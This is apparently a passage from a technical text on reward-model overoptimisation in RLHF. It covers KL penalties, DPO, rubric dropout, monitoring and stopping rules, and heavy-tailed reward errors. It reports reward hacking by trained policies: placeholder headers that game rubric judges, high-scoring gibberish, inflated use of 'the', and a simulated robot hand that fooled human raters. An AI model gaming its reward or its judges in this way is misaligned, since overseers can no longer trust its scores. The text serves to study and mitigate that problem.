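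In 2022, Gao and colleagues found that a policy of 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold score than one of 1.2 billion and gained less, but peaked at nearly the same KL divergence. They tried only those two sizes, and a more recent result suggests that larger policies peak sooner. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* used language models as judges, which wrote out their reasoning and then chose the better of two stories. With a judge of fixed size, a policy of 8 billion parameters peaked around training step 130 and one of 4 billion around step 320. Two smaller policies were still near their best when the recorded runs ended at about step 460. These peaks are measured in training steps rather than KL divergence, so the two results don't strictly conflict, but a stopping point found with a small policy may come too late for a larger one.

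### Why KL divergence cannot compare optimisers

PPO needed a far larger KL divergence from the starting policy than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, and it began to overoptimise at a larger divergence. Best-of-n only chooses among responses sampled from the starting policy, whereas PPO's updates build on one another. Without a penalty, PPO's divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

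Some of the KL divergence from the reference policy has nothing to do with reward. Suppose the reference policy begins a tenth of its responses with "Sure" and training happens to make the new policy do so every time. If nothing else changes, this adds $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$ nats without affecting the quality of the answers. A well-aimed change, on the other hand, can greatly alter behaviour while adding very few nats. Ten nats therefore corresponds to different amounts of optimisation in different methods. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score rather than KL divergence, best-of-n sampling and PPO looked much more alike, although PPO reached a higher peak.

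Surprisingly, the KL penalty let PPO reach a higher proxy score at a given divergence but did not improve the gold score. A stronger penalty made the run settle at a smaller divergence, much like stopping it early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to the training settings, so it doesn't show that penalties are useless in general.

Their formula also gives a rough estimate of the value of retraining the reward model along the way. If $k$ rounds each cover a distance $d/k$ with a fresh reward model, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same, the total is

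$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \ln \frac{d}{k}\right) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d) + \beta d \ln k.$$

The last term is the gain from retraining. It can't keep growing with $k$ for ever, because the formula fails at very small distances.

### The same curve without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the policy on the comparisons themselves, raising the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that overoptimisation still occurs, even though there is no separate proxy to exploit. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, with seven strengths of constraint. GPT-4 judged the results against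 the summaries in the dataset.

Quality rose and then fell as the policies moved further from the reference. With loose constraints, the best results often came after a quarter of one pass through the data. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, but so did a quadratic in $d$, so these data aren't enough to distinguish the two shapes. The smallest model overoptimised almost at once, while the largest model, when trained with IPO, showed little or no decline. In these methods the policy also serves as the reward model, so a larger policy means a larger reward model.

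Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to responses that appear in none of the comparisons. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the data contain one vote for A over B and one for B over A. If the reference policy gives A and B equal probability, DPO's loss is lowest whenever the new policy does too. A policy that gives A and B 50 per cent each therefore has the same loss as one that gives them 1 per cent each and puts 98 per cent on C, which nobody has judged. In the summarisation runs, neither the training loss nor the accuracy on comparisons was a useful guide to the quality of the policy's summaries.

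### Rubrics scored by a language model

Many recent systems replace the trained reward model with a rubric, a list of criteria written for each prompt. A language model judges which criteria a response meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model this way on medical questions, whose rubrics averaged about 30 criteria. Every 20 steps, they tested it on 1,000 prompts from a separate medical benchmark. They scored each response with the judge used in training and with a stronger model from another company, at 20 times the price per token.

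Both scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 per cent near step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72 per cent. In a second experiment, on science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points from its peak. Yang and colleagues rely on the shape of the curves rather than the size of the gap between them, because a judge that is too harsh by a constant amount would lower the whole curve without changing its shape. A judge whose errors grow as the writing changes could still change the shape, so they also looked at the responses. Late in training, these consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, which satisfy criteria such as "well-organized" on every prompt.

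Their remedy, rubric dropout, removes a random 30 to 50 per cent of the criteria from the reward at each step, always leaving at least three. The training algorithm samples 16 responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average, so all 16 must be scored on the same reduced rubric. Evaluation uses the full rubric.

Randomly dropping criteria is meant to make narrow tricks an unreliable source of reward. Suppose one response beats its group's average by 1 point on a single criterion, and another beats it by 0.1 on each of ten criteria. If each criterion has a 50 per cent chance of being dropped, both responses have an average margin of 0.5, but the standard deviation is 0.5 for the first and 0.16 for the second. Broad improvement gets a steadier signal than a trick that satisfies one criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this as motivation and don't claim to have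 shown that it is the mechanism.

Over steps 400 to 600, dropping half the criteria raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average score under the stronger judge from 28.2 to 30.1 per cent on medicine and from 50.4 to 57.4 per cent on science. The peaks barely changed on medicine (31.2 and 31.5) and rose from 67.5 to 69.8 on science. Most of the benefit therefore comes from a slower decline, though the science score with dropout still fell 16 points from its peak. An engineer who could stop the medical run exactly at its peak would gain almost nothing from dropout, but peaks are hard to find, so dropout is still useful.

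Dropping 60 per cent of the medical criteria did slightly worse than dropping none, perhaps because too little of the rubric remained. Near-duplicate criteria also weaken the method, because independent dropout at 50 per cent removes both criteria in a pair only a quarter of the time. Grouping similar criteria and dropping them together added a further 0.8 to 2.8 points. Nearly all of these results come from one training run per setting, so the smaller differences may be noise.

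### Monitoring a real run

Nobody has a gold score outside an experiment, and each available substitute can fail in a different way. A run should log at least the following.

| Signal | What it is good for | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward | Confirming that optimisation is working | Keeps rising after the true reward falls |
| KL divergence from the reference policy | Comparing runs that use the same optimiser | Harmless changes of style raise it, and a small harmful change may barely move it |
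| Training loss and accuracy on old comparisons | Catching broken runs | Can look the same in healthy and overoptimised runs |
| Length, repeated openings, variety of wording | Spotting templates early | Other kinds of exploit leave them unchanged |
| A stronger judge from a different model family | Frequent, affordable checks | Can share the proxy's biases or make new errors on unusual text |
| Fresh human comparisons | The closest measure of true reward | Small samples are noisy, and people miss some faults |

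Engineers should keep the raw KL values. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* had only smoothed logs for some runs, including impossible negative values, and couldn't use them to identify a safe limit. Engineers should also check the text of the responses. In one of the paper's settings, 94 per cent of the responses from the policy's highest-rated checkpoint (a saved copy of the policy) opened with the same line, but the gold judge, which came from the same model family as the training judges, still rated that checkpoint highly.

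The stronger judge should score responses to held-out prompts often enough to give ten or more readings before the likely peak. Yang and colleagues scored every 20 steps, which gave 12. Human comparisons can be less frequent, perhaps at every fourth or fifth check, with an extra round whenever the judge's score drops or the text statistics jump. This schedule is a judgement, not an established standard. Ideally, people compare responses from the current checkpoint and the best one so far, shown in random order and on new prompts. With 400 comparisons, the standard error of the win rate is 2.5 percentage points, so a result of 45 per cent is two standard errors below an even split. With 100, the standard error is 5 points, so the same result would be weak evidence of a difference.

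A reasonable rule is to stop when the current checkpoint loses by more than two standard errors in two successive human rounds while the proxy reward is still rising, and then go back to the best checkpoint. If quality were flat, ten rounds would give about a one-in-five chance of at least one such loss by luck, but less than a 1 per cent chance of two in a row. Requiring two losses also guards against stopping at a temporary dip. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which true reward can, under some conditions, fall and then recover, fall from the start, or never fall at all.

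Simpler stopping rules do badly. *EvalStop* (2026) compared ways of ending RLHF jobs automatically on a shared computing platform. Stopping when the training loss levelled off caught only 38 per cent of the overoptimised runs and ended 25 per cent of the healthy ones. Stopping every run at a fixed point ended 64.5 per cent of the healthy runs too early. A rule based on separate evaluations of quality ended only 1.5 per cent of the healthy runs, and 98 per cent of the runs it stopped were overoptimised. This result depends on having an evaluation the policy has not learned to exploit.

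The chosen checkpoint needs one more test, on prompts that were not used to choose it. The highest of many noisy readings overstates a checkpoint's quality, for the same reason that the highest-scoring output has often been scored too high. If 30 checkpoints were equally good and each reading had a standard error of 2.5 points, the one with the highest reading would appear about 5 points better than it was.

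Human judgement has limits that a larger sample doesn't fix. Gao and colleagues cite an example from the 2017 work on human preferences, in which a simulated robot hand learned only to look as if it was grasping a ball. It fooled the people judging the clips, so more judgements of the same kind would have confirmed the mistake.

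## Penalising distance from a reference policy

Monitoring shows that a policy has drifted too far only after it has done so. The most widely used constraint acts throughout training instead. It charges the policy for every nat of KL divergence from the reference policy, so moving away is worthwhile only if the proxy reward rises by enough to cover the charge. Writing $r$ for the proxy reward, training maximises

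$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where the coefficient $\beta$ sets the charge per nat.

Natasha Jaques and colleagues used this objective for sequence models in 2017, under the name "conservative fine-tuning", and later for dialogue as "KL-control". In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues combined it with a reward model learned from human comparisons and applied it to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. They used the penalty to keep outputs varied and to keep the policy in the range where the reward model is valid. They also needed it to keep the text coherent and on topic, because their raters judged only whether a continuation was cheerful or vivid.

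Without the penalty, a policy optimised for positive sentiment began two continuations of the same passage with "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The penalty protects fluency but not quality. One night, a coding error reversed the sign of the reward in a run where training still pulled the policy towards natural language. Raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low scores, so by morning the policy wrote fluent, explicit text whatever the prompt.

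### The best policy under the penalty

The objective has an exact solution. Define a new distribution by reweighting the reference policy:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

The constant $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $r(y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} + \beta \ln Z$. Put this into the objective and the reference policy cancels:

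$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\left[\beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} + \beta \ln Z - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right] = \beta \ln Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

Only the last term depends on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions are identical, so the best policy is $\pi^*$, often called the tilted distribution.

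Comparing two outputs shows what the tilt does:

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)}\; e^{(r(A) - r(B))/\beta}.$$

Each lead of $\beta$ in proxy reward multiplies the odds by $e$, about 2.72. A one-point lead therefore multiplies them by about 7.4 when $\beta = 0.5$ and by about 22,000 when $\beta = 0.1$.

The zero point of a reward model's scores is arbitrary and makes no difference here, but the scale matters because doubling every score has the same effect as halving $\beta$. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their reward model to have mean 0 and variance 1 on the reference policy's outputs. Without a step like this, the value of $\beta$ used in one project is little guide to the right value in another.

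### The penalty as Bayesian inference

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the formula as an application of Bayes' rule. The reference policy is the prior, the factor $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ is the evidence, and the tilted distribution is the posterior. For example, if $r(y)$ is the logarithm of the probability that a text is harmless and $\beta = 1$, the tilted distribution is the reference policy conditioned on the text being harmless.

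The same reading shows the effect of a small $\beta$. Suppose the reference policy finds two responses equally likely, and a classifier gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4 of being harmless. With $\beta = 1$, the first becomes twice as likely as the second. With $\beta = 0.1$, it becomes $2^{10}$, or 1,024, times as likely. Ten independent classifiers that all gave the same figures would justify that ratio, but here one classifier's output is counted ten times, along with any error in it.

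Korbak and colleagues also distinguish the loss of variety from errors in the reward. With no penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring output, even if the reward model is perfect. A chatbot trained this way could answer every request for a poem with the same poem, which few people want.

On this view, choosing a target distribution and reaching it are separate problems, and either can go wrong. Ziegler and colleagues measured how far training fell short of the target. They estimated the reward of the exact optimum by drawing many continuations from the reference policy and weighting each by $e^{r/\beta}$. After 2 million training episodes, their policies were still well below this estimate, though longer training closed most of the gap.

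Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account gives little help in choosing $\beta$ and does not yet explain why reward in RLHF runs grows roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$. The formula offers a partial explanation. If the reference policy's scores are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, tilting raises the average score by $\sigma^2/\beta$ at a divergence of $\sigma^2/(2\beta^2)$. The gain is therefore $\sigma\sqrt{2 D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, which matches the upper limit that Aouad and colleagues use. However, this compares the end points of runs with different $\beta$ and does not directly describe the path within one run.

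### Why the order of the two policies matters

KL divergence penalises new outputs heavily but lost outputs only lightly when the optimised policy is its first argument. If the policy drops outputs that make up half of the reference's probability and doubles the probability of the rest, the divergence is only $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats. With the arguments swapped, the divergence for that change is infinite, but it is only 0.69 nats if the policy halves the probability of every reference output and gives the other half to a string the reference never produces.

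The tilted formula has the same asymmetry as the usual order, because an output with zero reference probability keeps zero probability at any reward.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* points out that a standard language model gives some positive probability to every finite sequence of tokens, so in practice the formula penalises nonsense but does not rule it out. Take a nonsense response of 200 tokens, each with a reference probability of 1 in 10,000. Its log-probability is about −1,842, so it would make up half of the policy's output only if its reward exceeded that of ordinary answers by about $1{,}842\,\beta$. That is 92 points at $\beta = 0.05$ and 18 points at $\beta = 0.01$. The gibberish that Zhang and colleagues found scored about 26 points higher than GPT-5's answers. A lead of that size would be enough at the smaller $\beta$ but not at the larger one, provided that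 training found the response.

### Five outputs, worked through

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* includes an example small enough to calculate exactly. A policy has five possible outputs:

| Output | Reference probability | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

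The proxy reward is close to the true reward for the three common outputs and far too high for the two rare ones. The tilted formula gives the following averages at several values of $1/\beta$. The last column is the correlation between true and proxy reward among the outputs each policy produces.

| $1/\beta$ | KL (nats) | Proxy reward | True reward | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (reference) | 0 | 0.300 | 0.309 | 0.93 |
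| 2 | 0.23 | 0.527 | 0.513 | 0.80 |
| 6 | 1.15 | 0.785 | 0.666 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 1.69 | 0.856 | 0.616 | −0.65 |
| 20 | 2.66 | 0.923 | 0.398 | −0.99 |

Lowering $\beta$ at first moves probability from a and b to c, the best output. Lowering it further moves probability from c to d and e. The rare output d becomes more likely than c once $e^{0.12/\beta}$ exceeds $0.16/0.035$, at $1/\beta \approx 12.7$. With no penalty, the policy would produce only e, which has a true reward of 0.1.

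The correlation column explains where the peak falls. Differentiating the averages under the tilted distribution gives

$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[R]}{d(1/\beta)} = \mathrm{Cov}(R, r),$$

with the covariance taken over the outputs of the current policy. Weakening the penalty therefore helps as long as better outputs tend to score higher among those the policy now produces. The same reward model that looks excellent on the reference policy's outputs ranks the final policy's outputs almost exactly backwards.

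This suggests checking a real run by sampling pairs of responses to the same prompt from the current policy and asking people which is better. If they agree with the reward model only about half the time, weakening the penalty is unlikely to help, and if they agree less often than that, $\beta$ is probably too small already. The formula is exact only along the tilted path, so the check can indicate which way to adjust $\beta$ but can't locate the peak.

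Along the path in the example, the slope of proxy reward against KL divergence is exactly $\beta$. At $1/\beta = 6$, the last small step away from the reference increased proxy reward at a rate of 0.17 per nat. The optimum goes no further because the next step would increase the proxy reward by less than it increases the KL penalty.

### Where the penalty enters training

A response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so engineers can apply the penalty token by token. The PPO form of RLHF subtracts $\beta$ times the log of the ratio between each token's probability under the current policy and its probability under the reference policy from that token's reward, and adds the reward model's score at the end of the response.

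Many current projects use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which drops PPO's separate network for predicting rewards. GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt and computes an advantage $A$ for each one, usually its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. As *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) describes, PPO injects the penalty at each token and GRPO applies it as an explicit term of its own. For one token, the GRPO objective given in *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (2026) is

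$$\min\left[\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A\right] - \beta \hat K,$$

where $\rho$ is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated the batch, and $\hat K$ is an estimate of the divergence from the reference.

Moving the penalty outside the reward changes its strength relative to the reward, because GRPO divides the reward by its standard deviation but not the penalty. If the rewards for a prompt's responses have a standard deviation of 0.1, a coefficient of 0.04 amounts to a penalty of only 0.004 per nat in the original reward units. The penalty is therefore weakest when the responses score almost alike, and errors in a learned reward can then easily decide the ranking. But if all the scores are identical, the advantages are zero and only the penalty affects the update.

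The choice of $\hat K$ matters more than it seems. The obvious estimate is the log-ratio $\ln(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ for the sampled output. Differentiating it gives the gradient of $\ln \pi(y)$, whose average over the policy's own samples is $\sum_y \nabla \pi(y) = \nabla 1 = 0$. As a separate term in the loss, this estimate reports the divergence correctly but on average does nothing to reduce it. (Inside the reward it works, because there it multiplies the gradient.)

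A common alternative is $\hat K = u - \ln u - 1$ with $u = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi$, which has the same average value. Differentiating it in the same way on fresh samples gives, on average, the gradient of $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, which reverses the order of the two policies in the objective. Training with this gradient still pulls the policy back towards the reference, but the optimum is no longer the tilted distribution, which weakens the argument that nonsense incurs a large penalty.

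### Choosing and adjusting β

Engineers who use a fixed $\beta$ usually try several values. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, coefficients of 0 and 2 both led to poor human ratings, and values of about 0.01 to 0.02 gave the best results. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) swept $\beta$ with a learned reward model and a 1-billion-parameter policy. Larger values kept the policy closer to the reference but reduced exploration. The paper criticises the penalty for treating all departures alike, whether or not the reward model is reliable in that direction.

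A fixed $\beta$ does not fix the distance. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same $\beta$ and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore adjusted $\beta$ during training to hold a target:

$$e_t = \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}} - \text{target}}{\text{target}},\, -0.2,\, 0.2\right), \qquad \beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,(1 + 0.1\, e_t).$$

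Suppose the target is 6 nats and the policy is at 9. The relative error is 0.5, which is clipped to 0.2, so $\beta$ rises by 2 per cent. At that rate, $\beta$ doubles in 35 updates. Ziegler and colleagues used targets of 6 nats for descriptive writing and 10 for positive sentiment, and kept $\beta$ fixed at 0.1 and 0.03 for two summarisation tasks.

The controller's slow response can reduce reward. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023), PPO with an adaptive coefficient starting at 0.05 lost reward partway through training. The policy had already moved a long way, and the penalty grew until it dominated the reward. A controller can also miss its target. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) used adaptive control and still discarded every run that ended above 20 nats, because high divergence had coincided with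 repetitive text that exploited the reward. Even a controller that works perfectly only holds the policy at the chosen distance. In the five-output example, a target of 2.66 nats would keep the true reward at 0.398.

A hard budget maximises proxy reward subject to $D_{\mathrm{KL}} \le \delta$. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that the penalty is the Lagrangian form of this problem, so a suitable $\beta$ gives the same solution. In the example, a budget of 1.15 nats and a $\beta$ of 1/6 give the same policy. But doubling all the scores moves the policy further from the reference if $\beta$ is fixed, while the budget's solution stays the same. The drawback of a budget is that it encourages the policy to use all of it, even when the last nat adds almost no reward. Stopping a run at a KL threshold is a rough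 version of a budget, and Gao and colleagues found that it worked about as well as a penalty.

A limit on KL divergence gives some, but weak, protection against a bad proxy. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* derives a bound from a standard inequality. If the reward model's error always lies within an interval of width $M$, the average amount by which the proxy exceeds true reward can change by at most $M\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}/2}$. In the five-output example, $M$ is 1.0, and at 1.15 nats the bound is 0.76, while the actual change is 0.13. Above 2 nats the bound is uninformative because it exceeds $M$, and the change can never be larger than $M$. Ziegler and colleagues used KL targets well above 2 nats.

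Some engineers instead replace the reference every so often with a copy of the current policy and continue training from there. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts and judged it with a gold reward model. Its win rate against the reference summaries was 78.1 per cent with resets and 62.2 per cent with an ordinary penalty, and no fixed $\beta$ matched the resets. Two other models also gained, while a fourth did not (82.0 against 82.5). The exact optimum evidently does not predict where a training run of ordinary length will end up. According to the tilted formula, each round multiplies the probabilities by another $e^{r/\beta}$, so the optimum after $i$ rounds is the one that a single run would reach with $\beta/i$, and resetting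 should be no better than choosing a smaller $\beta$.

### What clipping does and does not limit

The clip in the PPO and GRPO objectives discourages large changes within a batch, but it does not limit the policy's total drift from the reference. It measures change from the policy that generated the current batch. Once a token's probability ratio passes $1 + \epsilon$, the objective gives no further benefit for raising it in that batch, but the ratio starts again at 1 in the next batch. If $\epsilon$ is 0.2 and a rare token's probability rises by the full 20 per cent each time, it is 38 times as likely after 20 batches.

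Some papers also penalise KL divergence from a recent policy. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) trained small models from scratch, so it had no reference policy, and it penalised divergence from the policy that had produced the current samples. Without this penalty, GRPO collapsed under a sparse reward and its error rose during training. This is evidence that the penalty steadies repeated updates on the same samples, but it doesn't show whether staying close to a fixed reference keeps a reward model accurate.

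### Which recipes still use a penalty

By 2026 many projects had dropped the reference penalty, nearly always for tasks where a program could check the answer. *TACLer* (2026) rewards a correct final answer with 1 and anything else with 0, has no KL term, and raises the upper clipping limit to allow larger increases in probability. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* cites two influential examples from 2025. Hu and colleagues trained a reasoning model with plain PPO and rule-based rewards, and Yu and colleagues removed the penalty from GRPO, arguing that a large divergence is acceptable when it supports better reasoning. Ackermann and colleagues report that the GLM-4.5 and Olmo teams also dropped the penalty.

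Researchers sometimes drop the penalty for practical reasons rather than on principle. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) dropped it when training a model for science and mathematics problems because the policy and a reference model would not fit together in the memory of two GPUs.

Other projects with checkable rewards keep a small penalty. *Trajectory-Refined Distillation* (2026) uses a coefficient of 0.001 for mathematics and code, *Target Policy Optimization* uses the same value on school mathematics problems, and Ackermann and colleagues report that the Kimi team kept a penalty for stability. At 0.001, moving 100 nats from the reference policy would reduce the reward by only 0.1, while a correct and properly formatted answer receives 1. *ReviewGuard* (2026), which trains a model to review scientific papers, uses a larger coefficient of 0.1, with the stated aim of preventing overoptimisation.

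Lambert reports that the penalty is still standard with learned rewards, and Ackermann and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on whether it should be. They ran the same kind of training with three kinds of reward and tuned the strength of each constraint. The figures for the reward model are win rates against reference responses, and those for the other two rewards are accuracy on school mathematics problems.

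| Reward | Policy size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward model | 0.5B | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| Learned reward model | 1.5B | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Learned reward model | 3B | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Language model as judge | 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Language model as judge | 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
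| Rule-based check | 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Rule-based check | 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |

The penalty helped at every size with a learned reward model. With the rule-based check, it lowered the smaller policy's score by 8 points and made almost no difference to the larger one. Even though the judge was given the correct answer, the unpenalised 1.5-billion-parameter policy ended far less accurate than it began. In the smaller policy's runs, Ackermann and colleagues found responses full of excess brackets and made-up HTML tags, which the judge wrongly rewarded.

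The last column shows Ackermann and colleagues' own alternative, which subtracts a multiple of the squared size of the gradient from the objective. This steers training away from places where a slight change in the policy would sharply alter the proxy reward, on the theory that narrow peaks are usually errors. It beat the penalty in every row, though they acknowledge that it could favour an error whose peak is broad. The policies are small, and most of the figures come from a single run.

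The division between recipes largely follows the kind of reward, and the tilted formula helps explain why. If every correct answer earns 1 and every wrong one earns 0, the tilt multiplies the probabilities of all correct answers by the same factor. Their relative probabilities therefore stay the same however small $\beta$ is, and as $\beta$ shrinks, the optimum approaches the reference policy conditioned on being correct. Learned scores rarely tie, so a small $\beta$ magnifies differences between good answers that may be nothing but error. A reward model is also reliable only on responses similar to those in its comparison data, whereas a correct check stays correct far from the reference policy.

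The success of the unpenalised recipes weakens Korbak and colleagues' argument that reinforcement learning without a divergence term leads to degenerate text. The argument holds for the exact optimum when the reward has a single best output, but many outputs can be equally correct, and real runs stop before reaching the optimum.

Checkable rewards can still be poor proxies. *Trajectory-Refined Distillation* gives a third of the mathematics reward for format alone, so a wrong answer in the right format earns 0.33. Ackermann and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics with a rule-based reward and no penalty, and grouped the test questions by how often the starting model had solved them. On the hardest group, accuracy rose from 11.7 to 15.2 per cent in the first 250 steps, then fell to 14.3 by step 1,000. Accuracy on the easiest group stayed at about 88 per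 cent.

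## When staying close to the reference policy is not enough

A policy can have a small KL divergence from its reference policy and still behave badly. A few outputs may score so highly that producing them once in a thousand responses dominates the average reward. The reference policy may give some probability to actions that the people it imitates would never take. In a long task, small changes to each action may add up and take the policy into situations that the reference policy never reaches. Each problem has a proposed remedy, though some are not yet practical.

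### Rare outputs with enormous scores

Suppose a policy raises the total probability of some set of outputs from $q$ to $p$ and otherwise keeps the reference policy's proportions. Its divergence from the reference is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = p \ln \frac{p}{q} + (1-p) \ln \frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

Now let the set contain every output with a proxy reward above some threshold $t$, and let $p = 10/t$. The average proxy reward rises by at least about 10, because a fraction $10/t$ of outputs now score $t$ or more. A higher threshold means that the policy produces these outputs less often, but the gain doesn't shrink. The KL cost depends on how rare such scores were under the reference policy:

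| Threshold $t$ | New probability of exceeding it | KL if $q = t^{-3}$ | KL if $q = e^{-t}$ | KL if scores are normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 | 500 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 | 5,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.020 | 10.0 | 50,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 | 5,000,000 |

In the first KL column, the divergence falls towards zero while the policy's gain stays the same. This happens whenever the scores have a heavy tail, meaning that the chance of exceeding $x$ eventually shrinks more slowly than $e^{-cx}$ for every positive $c$. With normally distributed scores, seeking rare extreme scores requires far more divergence than the tilted distribution, which would achieve the same gain with 50 nats.

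Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the proxy reward has a heavy tail under the reference policy, then for any target reward and any KL limit above zero, some policy reaches the target within the limit. The penalised objective therefore has no maximum at any $\beta$. If the true reward has a light tail, a policy with a tiny divergence can earn an enormous proxy reward while its average true reward stays almost the same as the reference policy's. The theorem shows only that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training would more likely increase both the proxy reward and the divergence, with an uncertain effect on true reward.

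In another experiment, a 1-billion-parameter model was trained on a reward with a deliberately heavy-tailed error. A reward model's score served as the true reward, and the proxy reward was that score plus a term that depended on how often the response contained the word "the". An adaptive penalty was meant to hold the KL divergence at 0.5. Midway through training, the responses were still reasonable but used "the" more often than usual. Later they used it a very large number of times, and the proxy reward passed a billion.

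There is a more encouraging theorem for light-tailed errors. If the true reward and the error are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, then the average true reward grows without limit as the penalty approaches zero. Kwa and colleagues prove a similar result for keeping only outputs above a threshold.

"Eventually" can mean only at extremely high thresholds. The earlier example of familiar and unusual outputs satisfies these conditions, yet its average true reward fell from 2.58 to 0.73 as the threshold rose from 3 to 6. The average would rise again at higher thresholds, but it would not regain its peak until the threshold was so high that fewer than one output in $10^{18}$ reached it.

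Independence is also a strong assumption. Suppose the reward model scores very good and very bad outputs exactly right, but makes large errors on those with a true reward between −1 and 1. Suppose also that the errors average zero and have a light tail. If we select only outputs that the reward model scores above a high enough threshold, nearly all of them still come from this range, so their average true reward can't rise much above 1. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this kind of dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw true reward fall.

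To find out which case applies in practice, they tested two reward models. Each model scored 30,000 strings of random tokens, and the larger one, which had 7 billion parameters, also scored 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model. The smaller model's scores for random strings looked roughly normal, as did the larger model's scores for the chat responses. The larger model's scores for random strings were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

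Random samples reveal little about the far tail, so they also searched for strings that the larger model would score highly. The best string scored 2.24, compared with an average of −0.33, and had a log-probability of about −1,340 under the chat model. A policy that produced it 1 per cent of the time would gain $0.01 \times (2.24 + 0.33) \approx 0.026$ in average reward. Its divergence from the chat model would be $0.01 \times (\ln 0.01 + 1{,}339.7) = 13.35$ nats. With the same divergence, a policy could produce only the best one in 630,000 of the chat model's ordinary responses, which would raise the average reward much more.

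Later searches have found far higher scores, but only at KL divergences too large to change this conclusion. If each of the 2,048 tokens in Zhang and colleagues' gibberish had a reference probability of 1 in 10,000, a policy that produced it 1 per cent of the time would have a KL divergence of about 190 nats from the reference, and the gibberish's 26-point lead over GPT-5's answers would add only 0.26 points to the policy's average score. Rare enormous scores are therefore not a good explanation for the overoptimisation seen in language models so far, but they remain a risk with new kinds of reward, such as uncapped counts or amounts of money.

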